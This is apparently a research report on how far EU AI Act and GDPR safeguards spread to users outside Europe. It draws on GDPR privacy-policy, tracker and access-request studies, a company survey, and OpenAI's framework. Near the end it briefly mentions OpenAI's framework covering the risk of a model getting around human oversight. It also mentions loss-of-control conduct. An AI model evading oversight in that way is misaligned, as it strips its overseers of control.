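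Pre-release testing is almost impossible to confine to the EU, because a developer tests a model once for all countries. The response to a bad result is easier to confine, since the developer could add a filter for EU users alone. But Siegmann and Anderljung think companies would feel pressure to fix the fault everywhere, partly because an American court could hold that they knew about it. They add, more speculatively, that some companies might separate their products and risk teams to avoid knowing about such faults.

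**Company governance and security.** Some safeguards in this layer are easier to confine to the EU than others. Protecting the weights against theft is hard to confine because a thief needs only one copy, from any data centre. A company-wide risk management system is cheap to extend beyond the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. But the cost of staff who deal with users grows with the number of users. A 2021 report put the number of Facebook's content moderators at between 15,000 and 35,000, and a company could hire such staff for its EU service only. For incident reporting, a company can use one monitoring system to detect incidents worldwide but report to the AI Office only those that the Act covers.

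Publication of a training data summary is hard to confine to the EU, because anyone can read the summary once it is on a company's website. Documentation that a provider gives the AI Office in confidence is not public anywhere. Commitments in a public document are easy to confine, because a company can publish a safety framework worldwide and still limit a commitment in it to EU users.

Product features that run outside the model, such as a chatbot notice or a filter on its answers, are usually easy to confine. Websites already do something similar. According to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, researchers visited the same 525 popular sites from several countries and found that EU users met 50.5% fewer connections to trackers. Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone simulated visits to 535 websites from different regions and found that some change their privacy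 menus by visitor location. Hidden marks in generated images are harder to confine, though they may take no more code. Because the Act also covers pictures made abroad and used in the EU, a company that marks pictures only for EU users may miss some it should have marked.

**Individual user rights** are the easiest safeguards to confine, because a right consists of a promise and the staff or software to honour it, and a contract can specify who has it. Suppose EU users can object to the use of their posts for training. The developer removes a German user's posts when she objects, but keeps those of a Brazilian who would have objected too. Both then use the same model, but only the German had any control over her data. Frankenreiter draws a similar contrast in privacy law, where a website can easily offer the right to deletion only in some countries but would find it harder to confine a change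 in the site's structure.

A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent because of its training or because a filter blocks the answer, and the user sees the same refusal either way. Comparing responses from two countries can reveal a regional filter, but identical responses do not prove that the safeguard is in the model. A company can also choose a filter because it expects to need different rules in different places.

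### Two forecasts from 2022

Two forecasts in 2022 used this kind of reasoning to predict how far companies would apply the draft AI Act's requirements outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this was likely for some high-risk systems, particularly those of large American technology companies. *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, by Alex Engler of Brookings, predicted a more limited effect.

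Siegmann and Anderljung agreed most with Engler about products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices and machinery. Manufacturers of medical devices usually design one product for both the EU and the US, and Siegmann and Anderljung noted that a second version could mean repeating expensive safety studies. Engler also expected manufacturers to avoid the cost of separate production lines, but doubted that the EU would set the rules alone. The AI Act leaves technical details to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones, so foreign companies and governments can influence the result. An American manufacturer might therefore help write an EU standard and then apply it worldwide.

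Engler also expected safeguards to extend beyond the EU on international platforms such as LinkedIn, whose systems for recommending job candidates learn from a worldwide network of users and would be difficult to divide by country. Siegmann and Anderljung agreed about rules that require changes to the underlying system, but pointed out that a platform could add human oversight or filters only in the EU.

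Engler expected a weaker Brussels effect for software that developers adapt to each customer. A firm that builds hiring tools already makes different models for different jobs and languages, so it can follow the Act for a client in Lyon and not for one in Chicago. It might keep activity logs for both, because it has already written the code, but leave out human oversight in Chicago. Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure about hiring tools. Controversy might push vendors towards the stricter standard, but the traits that predict success in a job could differ between regions, which would favour separate models. None of the three expected much direct effect on governments' own use of AI.

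A chatbot notice is trivial to add. Engler inferred from this that most websites would show it to everyone, although phone apps with separate national versions might not. Siegmann and Anderljung replied that it is equally trivial to show the notice only in the EU, so extension would depend on whether customers elsewhere saw it as a sign of honesty. The inequality supports their reasoning because, when *D* and *K* are both near zero, even a small gain or loss of business determines whether a company extends the notice.

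Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast for general-purpose models depended on whether the final law would cover them and whether compliance would require changes early in training. Engler's article did not assess these models.

Those forecasts remain untested because the EU postponed the high-risk rules. But the EU also added duties for general-purpose models, and most of these duties concern training, testing and security, where a second version would be expensive. Companies are therefore more likely to apply the EU safeguards elsewhere for these models than for most of the products the forecasts covered.

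Chatbot notices are easier to test. They have been compulsory in the EU since August 2026, so anyone can now compare what a service shows inside and outside the EU. A notice shown in Texas would still not necessarily be due to the EU rule, because a 2018 California law already required some bots to identify themselves.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, judged it too early to say whether the Act was setting a global standard, but thought political changes had weakened its reach. The US government had sided with its technology companies against EU digital rules, and the Commission was considering a pause. The later postponement gives companies some reason to prefer a regional setting, which they can switch off, over redesigning a product worldwide for a rule that may change.

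### Why a company's motive affects the credit

Frankenreiter distinguishes companies that extend a standard because separate versions cost too much from those that extend it for other reasons. He calls the first case a *cost-based California effect*, after the idea that carmakers built all their American cars to California's strict emission rules. The two cases differ in what a company would do if keeping two versions became free. One that had extended the safeguard only to save money would drop it outside the EU, while one that gained more from it there than it cost (*G* > *K*) would keep it.

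That gain might come from customers who value the safeguard, good publicity, or convincing legislators that they need not act. Crum argues that AI companies in particular need regulation to win public trust, which would increase the benefit of visible compliance. Frankenreiter studied American websites after the GDPR and found that larger ones were more likely to give users everywhere the same stronger rights, the opposite of what the cost explanation predicts.

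Standards can also spread abroad through staff and contracts. In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found that EU privacy terms spread more often to the American policies of firms with a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that compliance staff pass norms and resources across borders. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of four African countries, identifies contracts with EU clients as one way the Act's standards reach organisations, even where the Act may not bind them directly.

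An EU rule can cause a company to offer a safeguard abroad even when the company gains from doing so. Suppose a system for human review costs €10 million to build and, once built, would bring a net gain of €5 million over its lifetime, all of it outside the EU. No company would build it for that gain alone. But if EU law forces a company to build it, offering it elsewhere becomes profitable. The company then extends the right voluntarily, though it would not have done so without the EU rule. Frankenreiter mentions two other ways this can happen. A foreign law can help customers recognise a high-quality product, or make them care about a problem they had overlooked.

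Local actors can make the most difference when the benefit of extending a safeguard, *G*, decides whether the company extends it. In the first case in the table of invented costs, the company would use one model worldwide even if *G* were zero, so a Californian campaign for the same training safeguard would add nothing. For human review, the company saves €15 million a year by confining the right to the EU. If a campaign threatened enough bad publicity to raise *G* from €4 million to €20 million, *K* − *G* would fall from €16 million to zero, and the company would extend the right. If it would never have built the system without the EU rule, users outside the EU would have the right because of both the rule and the campaign.

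A company can also reverse a voluntary extension more easily, because treating EU and non-EU users differently would not cost it much. Frankenreiter gives the example of Airbnb, whose American privacy policy in April 2018 let users ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019, the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Facebook had a uniform privacy policy but turned on face recognition automatically for users outside the EU. A local law that prevents such a reversal adds protection even if nothing changes on the day the law takes effect.

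### Scoring a safeguard

The table below gives each safeguard a rough score from 0 (very hard to confine to the EU) to 8 (very easy). For a company with one worldwide service and separate legal terms for EU users, removing dangerous biology from its training data might score 1, because only the third question earns a point. Hidden marks in its images might score 3. They get two points because software can add them by location, only one because marked images also reach people elsewhere, and none on the other questions. A right to object to training might score 8.

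For a score of 0 to 2, a spillover share near 1 is a reasonable starting point. For a score of 6 to 8, the starting point should be near 0, unless extending the safeguard costs almost nothing or benefits the company. Scores in between are of little use without direct evidence of what the company does. The question of whether the safeguard needs another training run can outweigh all the others.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
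|---|---|---|---|
| What would a second version need? | Another training run, or a repeat of the main tests | A separately fine-tuned model, or a second team | A filter, a setting or a contract term |
| Can the company keep the benefit from people outside the EU? | No, they use the same model or can read the same document | In part | Yes |
| Can the company tell which uses EU rules cover? | Rarely, because the output crosses borders | Usually, but mistakes could be costly | Reliably, for example from account records |
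| Does the company already separate this part of its service by region? | No | In part | Yes |

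## What companies did outside Europe when the GDPR took effect

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. The regulation gives people the right to see, correct, delete and transfer the data that organisations hold about them, and to object to some uses of it. Companies must have a legal ground for each use. Johnson puts the maximum fine at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

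On the scale above, most of these rights would score close to 8. The law also gave websites a reason to make changes that would score lower, such as dropping advertising trackers from their design. Researchers have measured both kinds of response, so the GDPR can be used to check predictions based on divisibility.

### Worldwide policies and separate ones

In the spring of 2018, Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere, while Amazon and WhatsApp treated Europeans and Americans differently. Many commentators took the Google and Facebook changes as evidence that it is impractical for a global online service to treat the two groups differently. According to Frankenreiter, Amazon gave customers in the US, Britain and Germany essentially the same privacy information until 22 May 2018, when it rewrote its European policies and left the American one unchanged. The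 new European text suggested that Amazon had stopped tracking emails in Europe and no longer used the location of people who visited the site on a phone. WhatsApp published a long account of GDPR rights on its German site in late April, while its American policy stayed the same from August 2016 to January 2020.

Facebook had owned WhatsApp since 2014, so the same corporate group had a worldwide policy for one product and separate policies for another. A company's policy for its best-known product is therefore weak evidence of its policies for other products.

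Microsoft made a more explicit promise than Google or Facebook. On 21 May 2018, Microsoft (2018) announced that it would extend the rights "at the heart of GDPR" to all its consumer customers worldwide, and it wrote the promise into its privacy policy. Associated Press' *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018) contrasted this with Facebook, which offered the same settings everywhere but had not promised European-style rights. The difference matters because a company can remove a setting in its next redesign, but if it breaks its own privacy policy, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against it.

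Microsoft made its announcement four days before enforcement began, which suggests that the GDPR prompted it. But the company also said that it had argued for a national privacy law in the US since 2005, so it may have wanted a single high standard anyway. In November 2019 Microsoft made a similar promise to honour California's new privacy rights throughout the United States. By 2020, Microsoft could have been granting Americans' deletion requests because of the GDPR, California's law or its own policy.

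Some American publishers blocked European visitors instead of complying. *GDPR Freeloaders*, a polemic against the law from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and the New York *Daily News* among them. Presumably they earned too little from European readers to justify the cost of complying. NPR, the American public radio organisation, stayed available but gave visitors who refused cookies a plain-text site. The *Washington Post* met the European standard with an EU subscription that had no advertisements or outside tracking, for $30 more than its basic annual subscription.

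Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook also changed its terms for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East, replacing its Irish subsidiary with an American company as the legal provider of the service. This change was not visible in its worldwide policy. The GDPR covers companies that operate from the EU wherever their users live, so these users could otherwise have claimed its protection directly. Frankenreiter reports that some commentators saw the change mainly as a way to avoid enforcement. Facebook achieved something similar to moving consumers out of a regulator's reach, which Bradford's theory assumes a company cannot do, by changing which company they had a contract with.

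### Identical documents, unequal protection

In 2018, Pinterest's American users saw the same privacy policy as its European users. The policy listed rights that closely followed the GDPR, but gave them only to users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These users could see their data, have it corrected or deleted, object to its use, send it to another organisation and complain to a regulator. The list began "If you're an EEA user, you can".

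A policy that makes no such distinction can still leave people with unequal protection if the company's practice differs by region. Facebook said in April 2018 that it would use face recognition only if people turned it on, but outside the EU it turned the feature on automatically. The US authorities included this in a complaint against the company, which settled with the FTC for $5 billion in 2019 over this and other alleged misconduct. In this case, US consumer law helped enforce a promise that EU law had probably prompted.

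Even when a company's written terms and practices are the same inside and outside the EU, people outside it generally cannot use the GDPR's enforcement mechanisms. A German whose request goes unanswered can complain to a data protection authority that has the power to fine, while an American with the same promise from the same company depends on the FTC or state law. An analyst who finds the same document in two countries therefore still has to establish whom each clause covers, what the company does in practice, and who can enforce the terms.

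### Counting what the policies promised

Frankenreiter wanted to know whether most American services had behaved like Google or like Amazon. He collected weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 websites from late November 2017 to October 2019. The sample included 357 of the most visited sites in the US, excluding any run from the EU, and 336 leading sites in Germany and Britain. He recorded the version an American visitor would see for the US group and the version a European visitor would see for the German and British group.

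Many American policies changed around the time the GDPR took effect. Between April and July 2018, 49.9% of the US sites added at least 10% new text, compared with 5.6% between November 2017 and February 2018. But 37.3% added nothing. Like Google and Facebook, 18.4% of the US sites changed their policies so much that more than three-quarters of the text was new, compared with 43.8% of the European sites. The average American policy grew by about 570 words and the average European one by about 1,750.

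These two groups contain different companies, so Frankenreiter also compared 67 services that had both an American and a European version in his data. For 33 of them, the share of new text was at least five percentage points higher in the European policy. Because this comparison holds the company constant, the difference is harder to attribute to the kind of firm that operates in each place.

A rewritten privacy policy can leave Americans with the same rights as before, as Pinterest's did. To measure the rights themselves, human coders read the April and October 2018 policies of 246 randomly chosen sites and checked nine items that the GDPR requires. Seven were rights, such as the right to have data deleted, and two concerned the legal ground for using data. The coders recorded whether each policy met each requirement for everyone, for nobody, or only for people in the EU.

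| Sites and the visitors concerned, October 2018 | Sites meeting most of the nine items | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 96 European sites | 76% | 6.13 |
| 150 US sites, for EU visitors | 34.7% | 2.98 |
| The same 150 US sites, for US visitors | 6.7% | 1.23 |

The European sites had averaged 1.57 in April, so the coding seems to capture the law's effect. On the US sites, 52 policies promised Europeans most of the nine items, but only ten promised Americans as much. Since few if any American sites had met many of the requirements before April, the spillover share for privacy rights on these sites was about 10 ÷ 52, or 0.2, by this threshold. Based on the average scores, it was at most 0.4 (1.23 ÷ 2.98), if Americans and Europeans started from the same level.

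Some sites did extend the rights, and Frankenreiter examined what set them apart among the 70 that had strengthened protection for at least one group. Larger sites were more likely to treat all users equally, but a larger share of European visitors did not reliably predict equal treatment. In his model, a shopping site with about 22 million monthly visits and a tenth of its users in Europe has a 23.5% chance of offering everyone the same improved policy. The chance is 40.2% for a similar site with 113 million visits and 80.6% for a dating site of the smaller size. Dating sites' customers have an obvious interest in discretion, whereas it seems unlikely that these sites find it unusually hard to tell countries apart. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 70 sites.

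The study covers only what companies wrote in their policies, so it could miss changes in what they did. Privacy professionals whom Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed the idea that sites with Europeans-only clauses quietly granted the same rights to others. But a site that removed a tracker for everybody and didn't mention it would have counted as unchanged. The study also had no comparison group of policies that the GDPR could not have influenced. Frankenreiter relied on the timing of the changes and on how closely the new clauses matched the law's requirements. This is fairly strong evidence of the GDPR's influence when a clause appears in the expected fortnight and follows a distinctive list from the European law.

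### Why another study found 75%

Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Kevin Davis, law professors at New York University, seem to have found the opposite. They coded the policies of 177 firms before and after the GDPR took effect, comparing each firm's US-facing and EU-facing websites. They report that 75% of the firms used the same policy for both. In an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, Marotta-Wurgler says that the GDPR has had "a huge effect on US-facing practices".

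The two studies are easier to reconcile than their headline figures suggest, because the figures measure different things. The 75% is the share of firms with a single text, while Frankenreiter's 6.7% is the share of sites that promised Americans most of what the GDPR requires. A firm with a single text may still reserve the important rights for Europeans, or offer very little to anyone. In Frankenreiter's coded sample, 58 of the 150 US sites favoured Europeans, and the other 92 (61%) promised both groups the same. Equal treatment was therefore common in his data too, but at most ten of those 92 sites promised most of the nine items.

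The samples also differ. Frankenreiter took the most visited American sites, including some with little European business, while Marotta-Wurgler and Davis compared firms across a range of markets. A sample with many firms that have EU offices will show more spillover. The two studies also use different standards of comparison. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis compared American policies with the compliance they observed in the EU, which was far from perfect, and Davis says in the interview that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR. If a firm met four of nine requirements on both continents, a comparison with EU practice would show full spillover even though the firm failed to meet the law's requirements.

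They disagree more seriously about motive. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their results consistent with the view that firms extend EU rules to avoid the cost of running two standards. They also found that terms spread more often when they were cheap to honour, which is a low *K* in the previous section's notation. This is evidence that *K* matters, but not that *D*, the cost of a second version, was high. Frankenreiter's result for large sites, as explained earlier, is evidence against a high *D*. Both results can be true if firms gave Americans the inexpensive rights but could have withheld them at little cost.

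Frankenreiter's coding is more useful than the 75% figure for estimating the GDPR's effect on Americans' rights, because it records whom each clause protects. The 75% figure is better evidence on the narrower question of how often firms maintain two documents.

### Trackers on websites outside the law's reach

Most websites contact outside companies as they load, to measure their audience, show advertisements or play a video. Each contact can pass on data about the visitor. Peukert and colleagues counted these contacts on 110,706 websites between May 2017 and November 2018, 21 times before the GDPR took effect and 12 times after. They grouped the sites by whether the owner and the audience were in the EU. The law covers every group except sites with a non-EU owner and a non-EU audience, of which there were 68,567.

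| Website's owner | Website's audience | Change in outside providers contacted | Change in providers that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Cookies are small files that let a provider recognise the same device, so the last column is closer to what the GDPR regulates. The ratio between the bottom and top rows is about 0.3 for cookies, as it was for outside providers. This is higher than the 0.2 from the strict count of privacy rights, as one would expect of a change in a website's design, but the measures are too different to compare precisely.

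Peukert and colleagues are cautious about crediting the GDPR with the fall on sites that it did not cover, since they too had no unaffected comparison group, but several of their checks support the link. Providers that had disclosed collecting personal data lost about 6% of their requests relative to others. Piracy sites, whose operators have little reason to care about privacy law, showed no significant change. Contacts with Facebook fell much more sharply in late May than in March 2018, when the public learned of the misuse of Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which makes the scandal a less likely explanation for the drop.

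The sites in the last group may not all have been outside the GDPR's scope. The researchers inferred a site's audience from its domain name, language and traffic rankings. In 2018, owners outside the EU often could not tell whether regulators would treat them as targeting Europeans. Some may have removed trackers in case the law applied to them, rather than because they had chosen one standard for the world.

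Another uncertainty is that the main data came from computers in California, so even the figures for European sites show how those sites treated visitors from California. If the sites contacted even fewer providers when the visitor was in Europe, the 7.6% understates the effect inside the EU and the ratio of 0.3 is too high. Peukert and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from users' own browsers in the US and the EU, and again found a fall in both places.

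The fall outside the EU did not last. By mid-November 2018, sites beyond the law's reach were contacting more outside providers than before the GDPR. Their use of providers that set cookies had also returned to its earlier level by October. It then dropped again in all four groups, around the time Apple and Firefox released browsers that blocked tracking cookies. An analyst who compared only April with December would have found fewer cookies on American sites and might have attributed the drop to the GDPR instead of the browser changes.

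Unpopular sites accounted for most of the change, while the 599 sites that ranked among the world's thousand most visited changed little. Frankenreiter found the reverse, with large sites the most generous, probably because the two studies measured different things. Under the GDPR, a website can share liability for what its outside providers do with data, and a small site that cannot check on them can reduce its risk by using fewer. A small site gains little publicity from offering a worldwide right to deletion, but offering one may help a company such as Google persuade American legislators that they don't need to act.

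### Asking for the data from two continents

An analyst can see a company's privacy policy and trackers from outside, but has to exercise a right to find out whether the company honours it. Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, recruited nine people in Canada and eight in the EU to ask airlines and social media companies for copies of their personal data. They sent 80 requests in April and May 2018, and the analysis covers 35 companies.

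Canadian residents already had this right of access. A federal privacy law had granted it since 2001, in terms close to the European ones, but the Canadian privacy commissioner could not fine a company for ignoring a request. That law gave Canadians no new access rights in the period, so a change in how companies treated them needs another explanation.

Twenty companies received requests from both Europe and Canada, and 12 gave the same or nearly the same answer to each. Of the other eight, four gave the European the more helpful answer and four gave it to the Canadian. Google sent a Canadian a log of the internet addresses used to sign in but did not send one to a European, while Microsoft did the opposite. Mahieu and colleagues attribute such differences to which employee happened to handle the request.

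They then compared the answers with those in two studies from 2013. The share of requests to social media companies that produced a helpful answer rose from 1 in 11 to 5 in 21 for Canadians, and from 5 in 28 to 5 in 17 for Europeans, gains of about 15 and 12 percentage points. Someone who used Canada as the unaffected comparison group would conclude that the GDPR had achieved nothing. The same figures would result if companies had improved their service equally everywhere, whether because of the GDPR or for some other reason, such as the new tools that let users download their own data.

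Mahieu and colleagues estimate a 91% probability that answers improved where EU law applied and an 82% probability where it did not, after adjusting for the industry, the company's location and the persistence of the person asking. They describe the second figure as the likelihood that a Brussels effect exists, but it is only the likelihood that answers improved. The claim that the EU caused the improvement depends on Canadian law not having changed. The data are also limited, with only 11 Canadian requests from 2013, none of them to airlines.

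Their explanation is still plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who uses the text of local laws to explain how companies behave. The GDPR's rules on access differed little from those of the EU directive it replaced, but its penalties were much larger. If European fines led companies to build a system for answering requests, and they then used it for Canadians, companies began to honour a right that had been in Canadian law for 17 years more fully, largely because of the threat of fines in Europe.

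Anyone who repeats the experiment needs to have testers in different countries follow the same script, including the same number of reminders. United Airlines sent data to the European volunteer and not to the Canadian, but this is weak evidence of discrimination because the Canadian sent one email and gave up, while the European tried a broken web form, a telephone line and a dead email address before posting a letter to the company's headquarters.

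### What carries over to AI

Researchers can apply the same coding to the terms of AI services, marking each clause, including any right to object to the use of one's data for training, as applying to everyone, to nobody or only to people in the EU. They can also make the same request from two countries. Both methods take little effort, and either would reveal a clause like Pinterest's that a comparison of whole documents would miss.

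The numbers transfer less well to AI. A spillover share of 0.2 to 0.4 is a reasonable first guess for rights that an AI company grants by contract, and perhaps for notices and settings that it can switch by country. It would be a poor guess for testing a general-purpose model or securing its weights, which a company can hardly do for Europeans alone. The GDPR studies covered no comparable safeguard, since a website could remove even trackers for one visitor and keep them for another.

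The averages also describe hundreds or thousands of websites, most of them obscure, while only a handful of companies develop the leading AI models. Frankenreiter notes that four of the five biggest online services adopted worldwide policies, although only a minority of American sites did. Frontier developers resemble those four more than the typical site, both in size and in the attention they get from legislators. But Amazon had separate policies, so size alone doesn't determine whether a company adopts a worldwide policy. With so few frontier developers, it is better to examine each one than to apply an average.

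It was easier in 2018 than it is now to tell where a company's policy came from. The US had no general federal privacy law, and California's took effect only in January 2020, after Frankenreiter's data end. An American privacy policy that suddenly listed the GDPR's rights in May 2018 therefore had few other possible sources. A safety framework published in 2026 has several possible sources, so similar wording is weaker evidence of where the idea began.

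Peukert and colleagues thought the draft AI Act could spread EU rules abroad, as the GDPR had, because it applied beyond the EU's borders and allowed fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The final Act limits fines for providers of general-purpose models to 3%, below the GDPR's 4%. If Mahieu and colleagues are right that the prospect of fines changed how companies treated Canadians, the AI Act's influence abroad should have grown as August 2026 approached, when the Commission gained the power to fine these providers. Companies had begun to answer access requests better before the GDPR's fines were available, so some of that growth would have come early.

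The trackers returned within six months, and Airbnb retreated from its worldwide promise of deletion within nine months. This suggests that a count made soon after a deadline will overstate the lasting effect. An analyst who records which AI safeguards companies offered outside the EU in autumn 2026 should check the same companies again a year later.

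## Reading companies' policies and disclosures for EU influence

AI companies publish safety frameworks, privacy policies, annual reports and help pages, and many of these now refer to the AI Act. A reference can mean that the company complies with the Act in Europe, that it applies the Act's rules worldwide, or only that it is aware of the Act. An analyst who counts every reference as EU influence will overstate the Brussels effect and understate the effect of local laws.

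### Coding each measure at three levels

To keep these meanings apart, the analyst can ask three questions about each measure in a document:

1. Does the company refer to EU rules when it describes the measure? The coder should copy the verb too, since "complies with" commits a company to more than "is informed by".
2. Where does the measure apply? The answer may be everywhere, only in the EU, or unstated. The limit is often in a definition, a regional supplement or the clause that names the contracting company, some pages away from the promise itself.
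3. Is there evidence that the company changed what it does outside the EU? A new promise does not count. An older version of the product, the same request made from two countries, or a regulator's findings might.

Suppose a Canadian bank writes that its use of AI is "aligned with the EU AI Act", and that customers can ask a person to review the decision when software refuses them a loan. The bank refers to EU law, but whether the measure applies outside the EU depends on how the policy defines "customers". If the word means account holders at the bank's Dublin branch, people in Toronto get nothing from the measure. If it means everyone, the analyst still has to find out whether the bank now reviews decisions in Toronto that it would not have reviewed before. Even if it does, a Canadian regulator may have been the reason, so this would establish a change but not its cause.

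The analyst should code each measure separately, because one document can mix worldwide measures with measures for Europeans only, as Pinterest's privacy policy did in 2018. Measures with no stated geographic scope need their own code, because a coder will find a great deal of spillover by assuming they apply everywhere and almost none by assuming they apply only in the EU.

The third question is worth asking even when the answer to the first is no. A website that removed a tracker because of the GDPR had no need to announce it, and an American company may prefer not to credit the EU while its own government is attacking EU technology rules. An analyst who reads only documents that mention the EU will leave out such companies and miss part of the Brussels effect.

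Promises made to a local regulator need the same treatment. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ten leading AI firms committed in October 2026 to improve their data protection after a call for evidence by the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator. The regulator may well deserve the credit, but the commitment alone doesn't answer the third question. Answering it requires checking what the firms then did in Britain and whether they had already done it in the EU.

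### A survey of 2,972 companies

The largest count of references to the Act comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). The two organisations gave more weight to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, and within each sector they favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. They aimed to draw about 60% of the sample from developed markets.

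A language model then read each company's public documents and recorded an answer only where the text stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the companies, and the companies could correct their own entries.

In this study 13% of companies publicly claimed to follow a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the AI Act. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) adds that 47% of the companies citing the Act are based outside the EU, and that 35% of these are American. Each percentage applies to a smaller group than the one before:

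| Group | Share of the previous group | Companies | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in the study | | 2,972 | 100% |
| Claim to follow a framework | 13% | 386 | 13% |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% | 205 | 6.9% |
| Based outside the EU | 47% | 96 | 3.2% |
| American | 35% | 34 | 1.1% |

The most widely repeated finding was that nearly half of the companies citing the Act are based outside the EU. This is correct, but it describes only about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. The published percentages are rounded, so the actual number could be anywhere from 91 to 102.

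The original study also gives 28.7% as the share of companies following a framework, but the sector figures fit 13% much better. They range from 34.4% in communication services to 2.9% in energy, and most are below 15%.

### What "nearly half" should be compared with

If only a tenth of the companies in the study were based outside the EU, 47% would be a strikingly high share of those citing the Act, but it would be low if nine-tenths were.

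The sample contains 676 companies from Europe excluding Britain, 126 from Britain, 600 from North America, 1,279 from Asia, 150 from Latin America, 93 from Australasia and 48 from Africa. At least 2,296 of them, or 77%, are based outside the EU. The true figure is probably higher, because the study groups countries by continent and its European companies may include Swiss and Norwegian ones. If location made no difference, about 158 of the 205 companies citing the Act would be based outside the EU, but only 96 are.

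| | Companies in the study | Cite the AI Act | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based in the EU | at most 676 | 109 | at least 16.1% |
| Based elsewhere | at least 2,296 | 96 | at most 4.2% |

A company based in the EU was thus about four times as likely to cite the Act as a company based elsewhere. Nobody could cite the Act before it existed, so citations started from zero in both groups. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the spillover share for citations would be 4.2 ÷ 16.1, or about 0.26 at most. That happens to be close to the estimates from the GDPR, but adding a sentence to an annual report takes much less effort than giving people a right to have their data deleted, so the figure is weak evidence about safeguards.

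The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, emphasizes that the United States supplies more of the non-EU companies citing the Act than any other country. The citation rate is at least 5.7% among US companies (34 of at most 600), compared with at most 3.7% among companies from other non-EU countries. Company size may explain some of this difference. North America has 45% of the companies worth $50 billion or more, and companies of that size are nearly twice as likely as small ones to publish an AI strategy.

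### Foreign companies that the Act already covers

Euronews introduced the finding by claiming that the non-EU companies citing the Act "have no legal obligation to follow it". Nothing in the data supports this, and Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO themselves point out that the Act covers many non-EU companies. An American bank that uses AI to screen job applicants in its Frankfurt office has duties under the Act. When it cites the Act in its annual report, it may only be describing how it obeys the law in Germany.

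The study's sample skews toward large companies, many of which presumably do business in Europe. The number that cite the Act without being bound by it could therefore be far below 96. To find the actual number, an analyst would have to check whether the Act applies to each company.

Only 12% of the companies in the study that follow a framework cite the risk management guide from NIST, the US standards institute, and 10% cite international ISO/IEC standards. Both are voluntary. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO infer that companies are much more likely to follow a framework when it has legal force. If that is right, many of the non-EU companies probably cite the Act because it binds them, so their citations are poor evidence of voluntary adoption.

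Small coding errors also matter when so few companies give a particular answer. If the language model wrongly recorded a citation for one in every hundred companies that had none, it would add about 22 false cases outside the EU, nearly a quarter of the 96. A random spot check of 10% of the sample would include only about ten of the 96, so it could easily miss the problem. Someone with the list of names could read all 96 entries in a few days.

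We can answer only the first of the three questions from the published figures. An analyst with the company-level data could get closer to answering the third by comparing non-EU companies that cite the Act with others of similar size, sector and nationality that don't. For example, the Act's high-risk rules call for human oversight, and 12.4% of all companies in the study report a policy on it. If the companies citing the Act were no more likely than similar companies to have such a policy, we could infer little from the citation about what they do.

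### One OpenAI document for two laws

OpenAI closely resembles the San Francisco developer in this report's opening example. It says that its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both the framework that California's law requires and the public summary of a longer framework that it maintains under the EU code.

OpenAI's framework applies to models and has no separate rules for European users. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until further safeguards reduce the risk, and this commitment has no territorial limit. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models used only inside the company only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

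Parts of the text can be traced to one law or the other. OpenAI defines severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which closely follows the Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's description of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and the Californian definition lists the same four crimes. Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, is not in the Californian definition but is one of the four risks that signatories of the EU code must assess.

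Manipulation is also the risk on which OpenAI has done the least. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The EU code is probably why the document covers manipulation, but there is little sign so far that the code changed how OpenAI tests models.

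OpenAI uses the EU term "systemic risk" throughout, but explains that it means both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic ones. Counting EU vocabulary would therefore be misleading, because it would attribute to the EU alone passages that serve both laws.

Templates create a similar problem. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a template framework that anyone can copy. It draws mainly on the EU code's safety chapter, and less on common company practice and California's law. A developer that fills in the blanks will have a framework full of EU wording, even if it wanted the document only to comply with California's law.

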